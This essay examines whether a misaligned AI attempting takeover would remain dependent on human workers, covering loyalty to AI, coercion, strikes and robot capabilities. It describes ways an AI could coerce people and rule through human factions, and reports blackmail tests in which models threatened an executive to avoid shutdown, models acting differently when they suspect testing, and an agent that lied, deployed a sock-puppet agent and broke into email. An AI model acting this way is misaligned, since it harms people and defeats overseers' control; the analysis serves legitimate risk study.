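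A technician works thousands of hours a year, and no experiment has come close to persuading anyone to do that much work unpaid. Wages are a far more reliable way to get it done. Persuasion could be more useful for recruiting the few people who wouldn't help for money alone, such as someone with a key to the building or a manager who could delay a shutdown.

### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

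The protests over GPT-4o are the best evidence that people can become loyal to an AI. OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users objected, and OpenAI restored it within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and renewed protests did not bring it back. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026.

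Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13 percent described relying on it for work, and some did both. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai cautions that people may exaggerate their feelings when they write for an audience. Neither collection can show how common such attachment was among all the model's users.

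In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that GPT-4o flattered its users by reflex and was not trying to gather supporters, and they ask what a capable AI could achieve if it tried. That is a fair question, and the protests weaken one part of Lee's argument. He assumed that an AI would have no friends because it could not meet anybody, but some people came to regard GPT-4o as a friend through text and speech alone.

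But the protesters did not do what Lee said a conspirator must do. They publicly wrote posts and signed petitions for a product they were allowed to use. Nobody asked them to keep a secret from their families, break the law or work unpaid for a year, so the protests don't show whether they would have agreed. People might accept such requests more readily from an AI friend, as they do from a human one, but most would refuse even a human friend. No study has measured whether an AI can keep a person's loyalty for months while that person knows it is working against other people's interests.

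The protesters were also attached to one particular model. Many disliked GPT-5, even though it came from the same company and appeared in the same app, so a misaligned AI could not count on support from people attached to an earlier model. OpenAI could also see the attachment and respond to it. It presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements, and in September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

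The August protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. The model's supporters controlled none of the servers, but they won the extension by making OpenAI's decision to remove it unpopular. An AI waiting for better robots could benefit more from six months of ordinary upkeep at its owner's expense than from a few secret helpers.

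## Ruling people by force while still needing them

An AI that failed to win people's loyalty might still get their labor by making it dangerous to refuse. Its need for workers gives it a strong reason to keep them alive, but no reason to leave them in control. Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of takeover in CCF world* says that medieval lords probably did not think their serfs loved them, but they expected the serfs to keep working as long as the lords kept their side of the feudal bargain. The essay uses this comparison to explain why people might knowingly employ misaligned AI systems, but the comparison works just as well with the AI as the lord. The AI might need power over workers only for a while, because, as Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence, it could force some people to build the infrastructure that would make it self-sufficient.

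### Small governments and large populations

Rulers have long lived off the work of people they did not answer to, even when the rulers were few. In *The Thin White Line* (1980), the historian Anthony Kirk-Greene counted roughly 1,200 British administrators for about 43 million people in tropical Africa in the late 1930s, or about one for every 36,000. Local chiefs collected the taxes, and local clerks, police and soldiers did most of the daily work of governing. Many colonies made people pay a tax in cash, which pushed them to work in mines and plantations, so rulers did not need a guard for each worker.

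The historian Ronald Robinson argued in 1972 that this kind of rule depended on local collaborators and ended when the Europeans ran out of them. His account supports both sides of the argument about AI, because it suggests that a tiny group of outsiders can govern a population they need, but only while enough of that population finds it worthwhile to help. Colonial rulers could also send for troops from home, but an AI without robots would have no such reserve.

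Rulers have also brutalized people whose labor they needed. In the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, soldiers held women hostage until the men of their village delivered enough wild rubber (Adam Hochschild, *King Leopold's Ghost*, 1998). Historians dispute the death toll, but the population probably fell by millions. Leopold depended on rubber gatherers as a group, but he could exhaust one village and move on to the next.

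### How a dependent AI could make people obey

The simplest method is to threaten individuals, for example with the exposure of a secret or the loss of their savings. This suits an AI that needs one particular person, such as someone with access to a building. But a person who obeys out of fear wants the AI to lose, and may go to the police once that seems safe. Each victim would therefore be a greater risk to an AI in hiding than a willing ally would be. An AI that ruled openly would not need to hide, but it would still need someone to carry out its punishments.

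Threats against individuals also become weaker when many people refuse together. Suppose that an AI and its human police can punish K strikers, and that m people strike. Each striker's chance of punishment is then

K / m,

as long as m is larger than K. If K is 1,000, a striker among 2,000 has a 50 percent chance of punishment, and a striker among a million has a 0.1 percent chance. A ruler therefore has to stop strikes while they are small. An AI that read everyone's messages could find the organizers early, which human secret police have always found difficult and expensive.

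An AI could threaten to punish a whole population, and the punishment would be the same however many people went on strike. If it needed workers, it could not credibly threaten to kill everyone, because carrying out the threat would destroy the AI too. But it could threaten one city, or a country whose industries it could do without. The political scientist Robert Pape found in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that attacks on civilians rarely made governments concede, though the Netherlands did give in after the bombing of Rotterdam. A threatened government might also prefer a long blackout to obedience, and some of the people under threat would know where the data centers were and might attack them.

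Controlling food, electricity and money may be more effective, because an AI could withhold them from some people and not others. It might not have to seize that control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Takeover Not Required* argues that superintelligent systems would probably end up running much of the economy and infrastructure, including the power grid, the financial system and the internet, and could then take those resources for their own purposes. An AI that managed payments could stop a striker's wages and block donations from supporters.

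Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944 to help the Allied advance. The German occupiers brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed and blocked food shipments to the western Netherlands for several weeks. The strike lasted until liberation, but the blockade was one of several causes of a famine that killed about 20,000 people that winter. An AI with no replacement workers would be in a worse position than the Germans, because it would lose its own technicians if it starved them.

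Workers could also sabotage the equipment or cut the power. A technician can switch off a server room in minutes, but an AI with copies in a thousand similar data centers would lose only 0.1 percent of its copies. To stop it, people would have to act in most of those places at about the same time, so they would face the same coordination problem as strikers.

The strikes that would hurt a ruling AI fastest would also hurt the public. If power plant operators walked out, most of the AI's data centers might lose power within a day, but so would homes, hospitals and water pumps. Few people would want to start such a strike. Chip factory workers could strike without cutting off anyone's water, but the AI's existing chips would last for years.

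### Ruling through a human government

An AI could avoid much of this resistance by leaving a human government or faction in place. Officials would give the orders, police would enforce them, and most workers would keep doing their ordinary jobs for ordinary wages. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, raised this possibility in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said an AI could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company.

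That confusion would matter for strikes, because workers need to know whom they are striking against. Some would support the faction that worked with the AI, and others would think their political opponents had invented the danger. In his exchange with the skeptic about supply chains, Byrnes asked why an AI could not become a dictator as Stalin did. The skeptic answered that Stalin already held a powerful post, made and broke alliances, and was willing to wait, and that a successful AI takeover would probably look much like that. In most successful coups, the skeptic said, one group convinces everyone else that it is now in charge, without a battle, and industry keeps running.

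The human partners would protect the AI, but they could also turn against it when they realized that it did not share their goals, and they would control the police and the buildings. The AI would have to stay useful to them, keep them divided, or know something they needed to keep secret.

### When refusing to work brings rulers down

Gene Sharp, the best-known theorist of nonviolent resistance, argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that rulers get all their power from people who obey, provide skills, run the economy and punish others on the ruler's behalf. If enough of these people stop, the ruler has no power left. Sharp would have agreed with Lee that dependence on labor is a weakness, but he thought people had to organize to exploit it.

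In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of the German government, but he couldn't make the country function. Workers called a general strike, many civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after about four days.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested Sharp's idea more systematically in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. They attribute much of the difference to the larger size of nonviolent campaigns, since more people can join a strike than a guerrilla army, and to soldiers, police and officials changing sides.

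Even at that rate, nonviolent campaigns failed almost half the time, and the data leave out populations that never managed to organize a campaign. The rate has also dropped. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. She suggested that movements had come to rely too much on street protests rather than strikes, and on digital tools that governments had learned to monitor. An AI would presumably monitor those tools better than any government has.

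The findings about soldiers and police changing sides are the hardest part of this research to apply to AI. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) argues that institutions today fail if their workers leave, and that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians. Automation would remove both limits. Fisher worries about human tyrants with automated armies, but the point applies equally to a misaligned AI. While it still depended on people, though, the AI would not have such an army and would need human enforcers, who could desert as they always have.

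An AI would have some advantages over Kapp. Many copies of it could supervise workers one by one, and they would not get tired or take pity on anyone. If it needed 20 million workers, Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would allow more than ten per worker, though the chips could do nothing else in the meantime. But the AI would lack some of what kept colonial governments in place. A chief who collected taxes for the British could expect to keep his position for life, while anyone who helped an AI could see that it was trying to replace its helpers. That would give people a good reason to resist early, but each person might still decide that resistance was hopeless and take the wages.

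### Skilled work under threat

Force works better for some jobs than for others. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that threats get people to work hard but not carefully. A supervisor can easily see whether someone is digging fast enough, but will find it much harder to tell whether a skilled worker has been careless or has damaged something on purpose. Slave owners therefore often rewarded skilled slaves, sometimes with the chance to buy their freedom.

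On this theory, an AI could force people to shovel coal but would have trouble forcing engineers to run a chip factory, because an engineer could ruin a batch and blame the machine. Cameras and sensor records might help the AI catch mistakes that a human overseer would miss, but only if it knew what good work looks like. If it depends on the engineers because they have tacit knowledge that it lacks, it would struggle to judge whether they are holding back.

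Coerced specialists have nevertheless produced excellent work. Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2, one of the best Soviet bombers of the Second World War, while he was a prisoner of the secret police. He and his colleagues got better food than other prisoners and could hope for release, so the regime combined threats with rewards, as Fenoaltea's theory would predict. They also had reason to want their country to be able to defend itself, a motive that engineers working for a hostile AI would lack.

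Peter Liberman found in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that occupiers can extract a lot from industrial economies. Nazi Germany took more than a third of French output in some years of the occupation. It did this mostly by billing the French government rather than forcing people to work at gunpoint, and people kept working because they had to earn a living. An AI that wanted chips from an unwilling country might do best to copy this, leaving the factories, managers and pay in place and taking part of the output.

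### Models that tried blackmail

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published tests in which models threatened people without anyone telling them to. Each model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company and had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. It then read in the company's emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon.

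Many of the models wrote to the executive and threatened to reveal the affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the highest rate, 96 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta. Anthropic tested 16 models, and Willison quotes its finding that models from every developer used blackmail, leaks or similar acts in at least some cases when nothing else would save them or their goals. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail, but in one test the rate only fell from 96 to 37 percent.

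Because the researchers had arranged the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only option left, the 96 percent figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary office assistant would blackmail someone. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* notes that it was a simulation, and the company took it as a warning against giving models sensitive information with little human oversight. The result does show that these models could recognize a person's weak point and use it when they had a motive. It is unknown whether the threat would have worked, because there was no real executive to receive it. Getting someone to delay a decision for a day is also much easier than getting years of labor out of them.

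Later models did far better on the same kind of test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never behaved this way. But Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, as Claude Opus 4 had. In the 2025 experiments, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55 percent of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, and 6.5 percent when it wrote that it was a test. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator wants. A low score may mean that a model has become less willing to threaten people, better at spotting tests, or both.

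An incident in 2026 is harder to dismiss as artificial. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Christiano's account of a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating. To complete its assigned challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. When the person who maintained the code got in the way, the agent lied about what it had done. It created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. The task was small, and the agent used deception and social pressure rather than a threat of harm, but the agent itself came up with the idea of pressuring someone who stood in its way.

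### Forecasts of a takeover before robots

Christiano opened his lectures by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk for the next year alone closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year unless developers slowed down.

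These are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. They carry some weight because he was once less alarmed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

Wells's definition of takeover does not include self-sufficiency. He means that AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The military depends on civilians for its food, fuel and weapons, yet those civilians cannot stop it on their own.

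*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes the path Christiano has in mind. A group of AI agents inside a company gains control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. Häggström likens the start of this to a much worse version of an incident earlier in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name, recounts that agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July.

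None of the steps in this summary requires a robot that can repair a turbine or make a chip, so Christiano could be right about takeover even if Lee is right about robots. An AI that followed these steps would rule a country whose people still did all the physical work. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to be self-sufficient by 2036. If an AI took power in 2029 and became self-sufficient in 2036, it would have to rule its own workforce for seven years. Lee's median guess of fifty years would make that period much longer.

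Sharp's objection applies most strongly to the last step. Kapp also overthrew a government, but he held power for only four days. An AI that had seized the internet could disrupt payments and communications, but it would still need power plant operators to come to work the next morning. It might achieve this by changing very little, so that most people kept their jobs and saw no clear moment to stop working.

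An AI could rule people by force while still needing their labor, because taking over a government might require mainly software and persuasion, while replacing its workforce would take factories, materials and time. Some people doubt that this could last, because they find it odd to imagine an AI clever enough to subdue humanity but unable to build machines that work more cheaply than people do. Forecasters disagree widely about how long replacing workers would take. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

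### Once people are no longer needed

Strikes would lose their force as machines took over the work. The peace researcher Johan Galtung pointed out that nonviolent resistance works best against a ruler who depends on the people resisting. A ruler who wants only their land, or wants them gone, loses nothing when they stop work. A misaligned AI would depend on people's labor at first and later stop needing it, and many people would help to build the machines that replaced them.

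The AI might have promised to treat workers well in return for their labor. While it needed them, it would have a reason to keep that promise, since workers it had cheated might stop working. Once it no longer needed them, nobody could make it keep the promise, and whether it did would depend on its own goals, which people would reject.

A misaligned AI wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. One participant in the discussion *Humanity vs AGI will never look like humanity vs AGI* expects even misaligned AI systems not to be "out to get us". In this view, people would become old-fashioned and gradually lose influence, as older generations do when a culture changes. Patel notes that one of the main disagreements in the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil was how well future AI systems would treat people, given that current ones mostly seem nice. Keeping several billion people fed might also cost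 a rich machine economy very little.

But people could die even if the AI doesn't intend to kill them. Christiano, as Wells quotes him, thinks many might die shortly after a takeover "if we were unable to maintain a habitable environment". An AI that needs human workers has to leave them breathable air, clean water and enough farmland. Once it no longer needs them, it can save resources by not preserving these, and its factories and power plants could spread over the land where people live.

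## Whether robots could do the physical work

Workers have power over an AI only while no machine can do their jobs. The third premise of the argument from human labor is that a misaligned AI could not soon replace them with machines. That depends both on how many robots exist and on whether they can do the necessary tasks, such as plugging in a cable.

### Bad bodies or bad brains

Cotra and Lee discussed why humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra thought the main problem was their brains rather than their bodies, as it had been for self-driving cars. Lee thought the bodies were also far from good enough. If Cotra is right, an AI capable enough to attempt a takeover could probably supply better brains itself, and existing robots would become useful almost at once. If Lee is right, somebody would first have to design, test and manufacture better bodies, which would take longer and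 initially need human labor.

One way to tell whether a robot's body or its software is the limit is to let a skilled person control it. If the person succeeds where the software fails, the body was good enough for that task. Chen, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *RoboDojo* (2026), a test that universities run without company funding. They tried ten control programs on 18 tabletop tasks, such as hanging up mugs and putting the cap on a pen, with three kinds of two-armed robot. Each program had trained on 100 demonstrations of every task and got ten attempts at each. The best program succeeded 12.8 percent of the time, while people who operated the same arms remotely succeeded every time.

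The software therefore leaves most of what these arms can do unused. The perfect human score is weaker evidence of the arms' abilities than it seems, because the researchers collected the training demonstrations by remote control and probably would not have kept a task that people could not do that way. The operators were also experts with more than 1,500 hours of practice each, and none of the tasks was heavy, dirty or outdoors.

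Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives older examples in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, and have since used such machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But the arms could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, which made the arms too expensive for anything but repetitive work.

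Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that hardware would soon limit what robots could do with better software. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, but the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry only 9, and the Shadow hand, which its maker advertises as the most advanced in the world, only 4. Electric motors small enough to fit in a finger also perform poorly. An AI could suggest new materials for artificial muscles and skin, but someone would still have to test whether they survive a month of hard use.

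A reader replied that a very capable AI would not need to wait for this research, because it could pilot the robots that people already operate remotely. People learn to use an unfamiliar robot in hours, and a superintelligent AI should be at least as good. This is a strong reply for any job that a person can do through an existing robot. Hardware would still limit the AI in other jobs, so it matters how many of those there are.

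### Counting the tasks

Binder tries to answer this in the fifth part of a series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes that AI can already do any job a person can do remotely, and asks whether we would know what machines to build for the rest.

He starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. He keeps the production methods of 2017, replaces the workers with chips and robots, and works out which industries would be needed by an economy whose purpose was to build more of itself. They are mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. Restaurants, schools and law firms almost disappear, as do many of the jobs that people find it hardest to imagine a robot doing, such as looking after babies.

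Next, he uses O\*NET, a US database of what people do at work, to break the occupations in these industries into activities, and weights each activity by the number of people who perform it. Suppose an economy employs 900 machinists, whose work is half manual, and 100 accountants, who do no manual work. The manual share of its labor is then 900 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 45 percent. Finally, he sorts the activities by what a machine would need to take them over. The last three rows of the table divide the 33 percent of labor that requires movement and dexterity.

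| Kind of work | Share of labor | What could replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible from a remote desk | Over half | Software, or nothing |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors and AI control on the same machine |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Manual work in factories | About 17% | Robot arms and simple grippers |
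| Manual work outdoors | About 11% | New kinds of construction and mining machines |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Roughly humanoid robots |

Binder considers factories the easiest place for robots, because a company can arrange the whole building around them. People there still do the jobs that vary too much to program, such as picking loose parts out of a bin. He expects AI-controlled robots to take over most of these jobs, since robots with simple grippers have already done similar tasks when a person operated them. The main exception is wiring. Machines can cut, strip and splice cables, but none can lay out a complete wire harness, because loose cables bend in ways that are hard to predict.

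His case that robots could do construction work is weaker. He points out that the pieces are large and the work is coarse, and he imagines a boom lift with robot arms in place of the workers' basket. But nobody sells such a machine, and he says he did not grade the construction tasks one by one.

He thinks maintenance and repair would be the hardest work to automate, because breakdowns are never routine and the broken part is often in a cramped place. He expects automation to come last to work that people do blind and by feel, such as joining connectors behind a flange or reaching fasteners inside a cabinet, because today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. If we had to automate everything now, he guesses that we would fail at a few percent of tasks and that machines could do a larger share only awkwardly.

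These percentages are less reliable than they look. Sorting the activities takes judgment, and real jobs often mix the categories. For example, deciding whether a pump is worn counts as perception, but a technician may have to take the pump apart first. US data are also a poor guide to the most advanced chip factories, most of which are in Taiwan. And the count assumes an AI that can do any remote job, which Binder says does not exist yet. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show very fast industrial growth to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

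A larger problem is that a small share of the labor can be indispensable. Binder has a good answer to this for economic growth, but it does not help an AI that wants to be independent. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. But an AI that needed 20 million workers would still need a million of them to produce the same output after machines took over 19 tasks in 20. Maintenance and repair may be only 6 percent of the labor, but without them power plants and data centers would gradually stop.

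### Touch and the human hand

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, is much more pessimistic. Humanoid robot companies hope to sell machines that can replace people in manual jobs and do the work as well for less money. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect this within decades.

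He argues first that dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a demonstration filmed at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly, gave up on a match that had fallen on the table, and took four times as long.

Brooks then argues that robots are learning from the wrong data. Computers learned to recognize speech from recordings, after telephone engineers had spent decades working out which parts of the signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. When he wrote in 2025, Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots on videos of people's hands, which show the movements but not the forces. He expected that nobody would profit from humanoids with even minimal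 dexterity for more than ten years.

The demonstration with the match only partly supports him. It shows how much people rely on touch, but the woman did light the match, even without time to get used to numb fingers. Binder notes that people whose hands are permanently numb learn to guide them by sight. Amputees farm, weld and do construction work with split hooks, which are just two rigid fingers on a cable.

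One of Brooks's readers mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work requires. He added that people without arms can't do factory jobs either unless somebody restructures the jobs, and the makers of humanoids claim no restructuring will be necessary.

That reply narrows his argument. Brooks may well be right that humanoids will not take over existing jobs in unchanged workplaces, but an AI that wanted to do without people would have no reason to limit itself to humanoids or to leave workplaces unchanged. Brooks expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, many with wheels, grippers and suction cups.

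Factories can avoid much of the need for hands. A robot arm does not have to grip a welding torch if the torch is bolted to it. Equipment can consist of modules that a machine swaps out, with pins that guide each new one into place. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could probably still do most tasks, though the world's machines might need bigger knobs. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* adds that tasks requiring human-like adaptability are among the hardest to automate but also the least important, because they are so rare.

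These replies are convincing for factories that haven't been built yet, but an AI would also inherit old power plants, whose bolts and valves are placed for human arms. Its robots would have to work on these plants as they are until it could replace them. Rare tasks also matter more for survival than for growth. A large transformer may run for decades without failing, but if it fails and there is no spare, everything that depends on it loses power.

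Brooks's claim about video looks weaker than it did in 2025. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that Figure decided to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. In September 2026, the company published results for robots that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never seen. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a version not trained on the human behavior data. These results come from Figure itself. Folding a towel also requires little force or precision, so the results don't show that video can teach a robot to tighten a bolt it cannot see.

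Touch sensors are improving as well. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a robot hand with more than 1,000 sensors in each fingertip, about as many as a human fingertip has. Robots still have to learn to use the signals, and Brooks expects robot hands to remain well behind human ones for at least another decade.

### Breakdowns and the last 1 percent

Lee worries at least as much about wear. He describes a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. If a motor in a robot's elbow wore out every week and the robot had to go back to the factory, hardly anyone would buy it.

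An AI without human workers would face a different test, which is whether its robots could keep one another running. Suppose that a robot works for U hours between breakdowns and that another robot needs R hours to repair it. The robots then spend a share

R / U

of their working time on repairs. If they break down every 100 hours and each repair takes 10, that share is 10 percent, which an AI could easily tolerate. If each repair takes 100 hours, they have no time for anything else. A weekly breakdown could thus ruin a robot company without stopping an AI. But the robots would need spare motors, and they would have to be good at repair, which is among the hardest jobs on Binder's list.

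Lee's other argument is that companies automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest. For most factory tasks, he says, a simple robot can do 90 percent of the work if a person sets a box of parts next to it, and paying that person is cheaper than buying a robot that can walk over and fetch the box. People also have to unload self-driving trucks and fix the machines. He would take a rapid rise in humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, since they could do the leftover work.

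The last 1 percent is also technically difficult. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99 percent of driving situations correctly ten years ago, but that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. That difference adds up in a job with many steps. If each step of a 20-step repair has a 99 percent chance of going right, the whole repair succeeds only 82 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent per step, it succeeds 99.8 percent of the time. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, remembers a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich, and reports that a Waymo taking him home in San Francisco in 2026 dropped him off in the wrong place.

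Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of the remaining work. She points out that programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because their training was broad. She thinks physical skills will follow the same pattern. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of robots and other physical AI, are less sure. They argue that a superintelligent language model could not solve robotics as a single problem, because different actions require different skills, many of which AI will have to learn through training in the real world.

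People still do some of the work in Lee's last 1 percent only because hiring them costs less than automating it. An AI that wanted independence might pay far more than any company would to replace the last worker at a power plant. But it would still need a robot that could do the job, and companies have little reason to develop one while human labor is cheaper.

### What robots could do in late 2026

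Recent results favor Cotra's view that better brains would make existing bodies much more useful. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two general language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now control robots better than any system designed for the purpose. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent over one year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Robot bodies probably couldn't have improved much in three months, so most of the recent gain probably came from software. But Playground also found that robots were still slow and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

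Robots have had particular difficulty with unfamiliar situations. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published simulation results for 30 robot control programs. No program succeeded more than 1.7 percent of the time on tasks outside its training, while people succeeded 80 percent of the time. The program with the best overall result scored about 22 out of 100 in familiar scenes, but less than 2 when the researchers changed the lighting, background and clutter on the table.

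That program succeeded in 8.8 percent of attempts overall. By December 1, a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI had raised the record to about 36 percent, as the Chinese news site 环球网 reports in *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). People had scored 76 percent on the same test, so the best software rose from about a ninth of the human score to almost half in five months.

Robots can often adapt to a new job with extra training. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets other companies adapt the developer's models to each application using data uploaded from their own robots. Future robots may need less of this training. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that one of the developer's models folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms, although it had learned folding only on much smaller, hobby-grade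 robots.

Robots can also improve with practice. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pick a toy-like carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. Under unfamiliar conditions, it succeeded in 8 of 25 attempts at first and in 17 of 25 after two rounds of further learning. That is rapid progress, but the robot still failed about a third of the time, which is too often for a technician's work at a power plant.

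### The jobs that keep AI running

Some of the work that AI depends on most urgently is easier for machines than the rest. For example, pushing coal onto a power plant's conveyor with a bulldozer doesn't require robot hands. Mines already use driverless haul trucks, and some construction sites use driverless excavators, so an AI might be able to do this job fairly early.

Power lines are harder to maintain, but a machine can already do part of the work. In 2024, the Japanese railway company JR West began using a large two-armed robot, mounted on a truck, to maintain overhead lines. A worker in the cab wears a headset and moves the robot's arms by remote control. An AI that could do this worker's job could operate the same robot, but the robot still could not crawl under a house to connect a fiber-optic cable.

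Chip factories already move silicon wafers between machines on automated overhead tracks. If Lee is right that people remain there mainly to fix the equipment, almost all the work left for robots to take over is maintenance, much of which requires tacit knowledge.

Data centers are probably easier for robots to maintain, because a technician can pull out a broken server and repair it elsewhere or throw it away. But someone still has to unplug and reconnect the cables. The closest task in Chen and colleagues' physical tests was plugging in a charger, and all ten programs failed every attempt, 100 in total. One of the programs had stacked bowls in 7 of 10 attempts. People controlling the same arms plugged in the charger every time, so the failures came from the software rather than the arms.

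That test used a tidy, well-lit table, and a rack full of cables would be harder. It also predates the language models that now lead the rankings. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a steep rise over the next three months. Robots may therefore soon take over plugging in cables that a camera can see.

It could take longer before robots can handle cables behind a cabinet. Binder expects people, directed by AI, to keep doing some of this work by feel while machines take over the rest. Much of the work left to people would require a human hand but no rare expertise, so the AI could easily replace anyone who refused.

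## How long the dependence could last

The number of robots matters as well as their skill, because a robot that can plug in a cable is useful to an AI only if there is one in the building. People's chance to correct a misaligned AI depends on how long the period of dependence lasts, from the arrival of AI capable enough to attempt a takeover to the arrival of AI that could carry on without people. If the first came in 2030 and the second in 2032, people would have two years. If the second is fifty years away, which is Lee's median guess, they would have more than forty.

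### Robots in use today

Most robots that do heavy or precise work are in factories. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China. The federation expects installations to rise to 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth.

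Humanoid robots are much rarer. The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the same firm's data, gives more than 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026, which brings the total since the start of 2025 to about 54,000.

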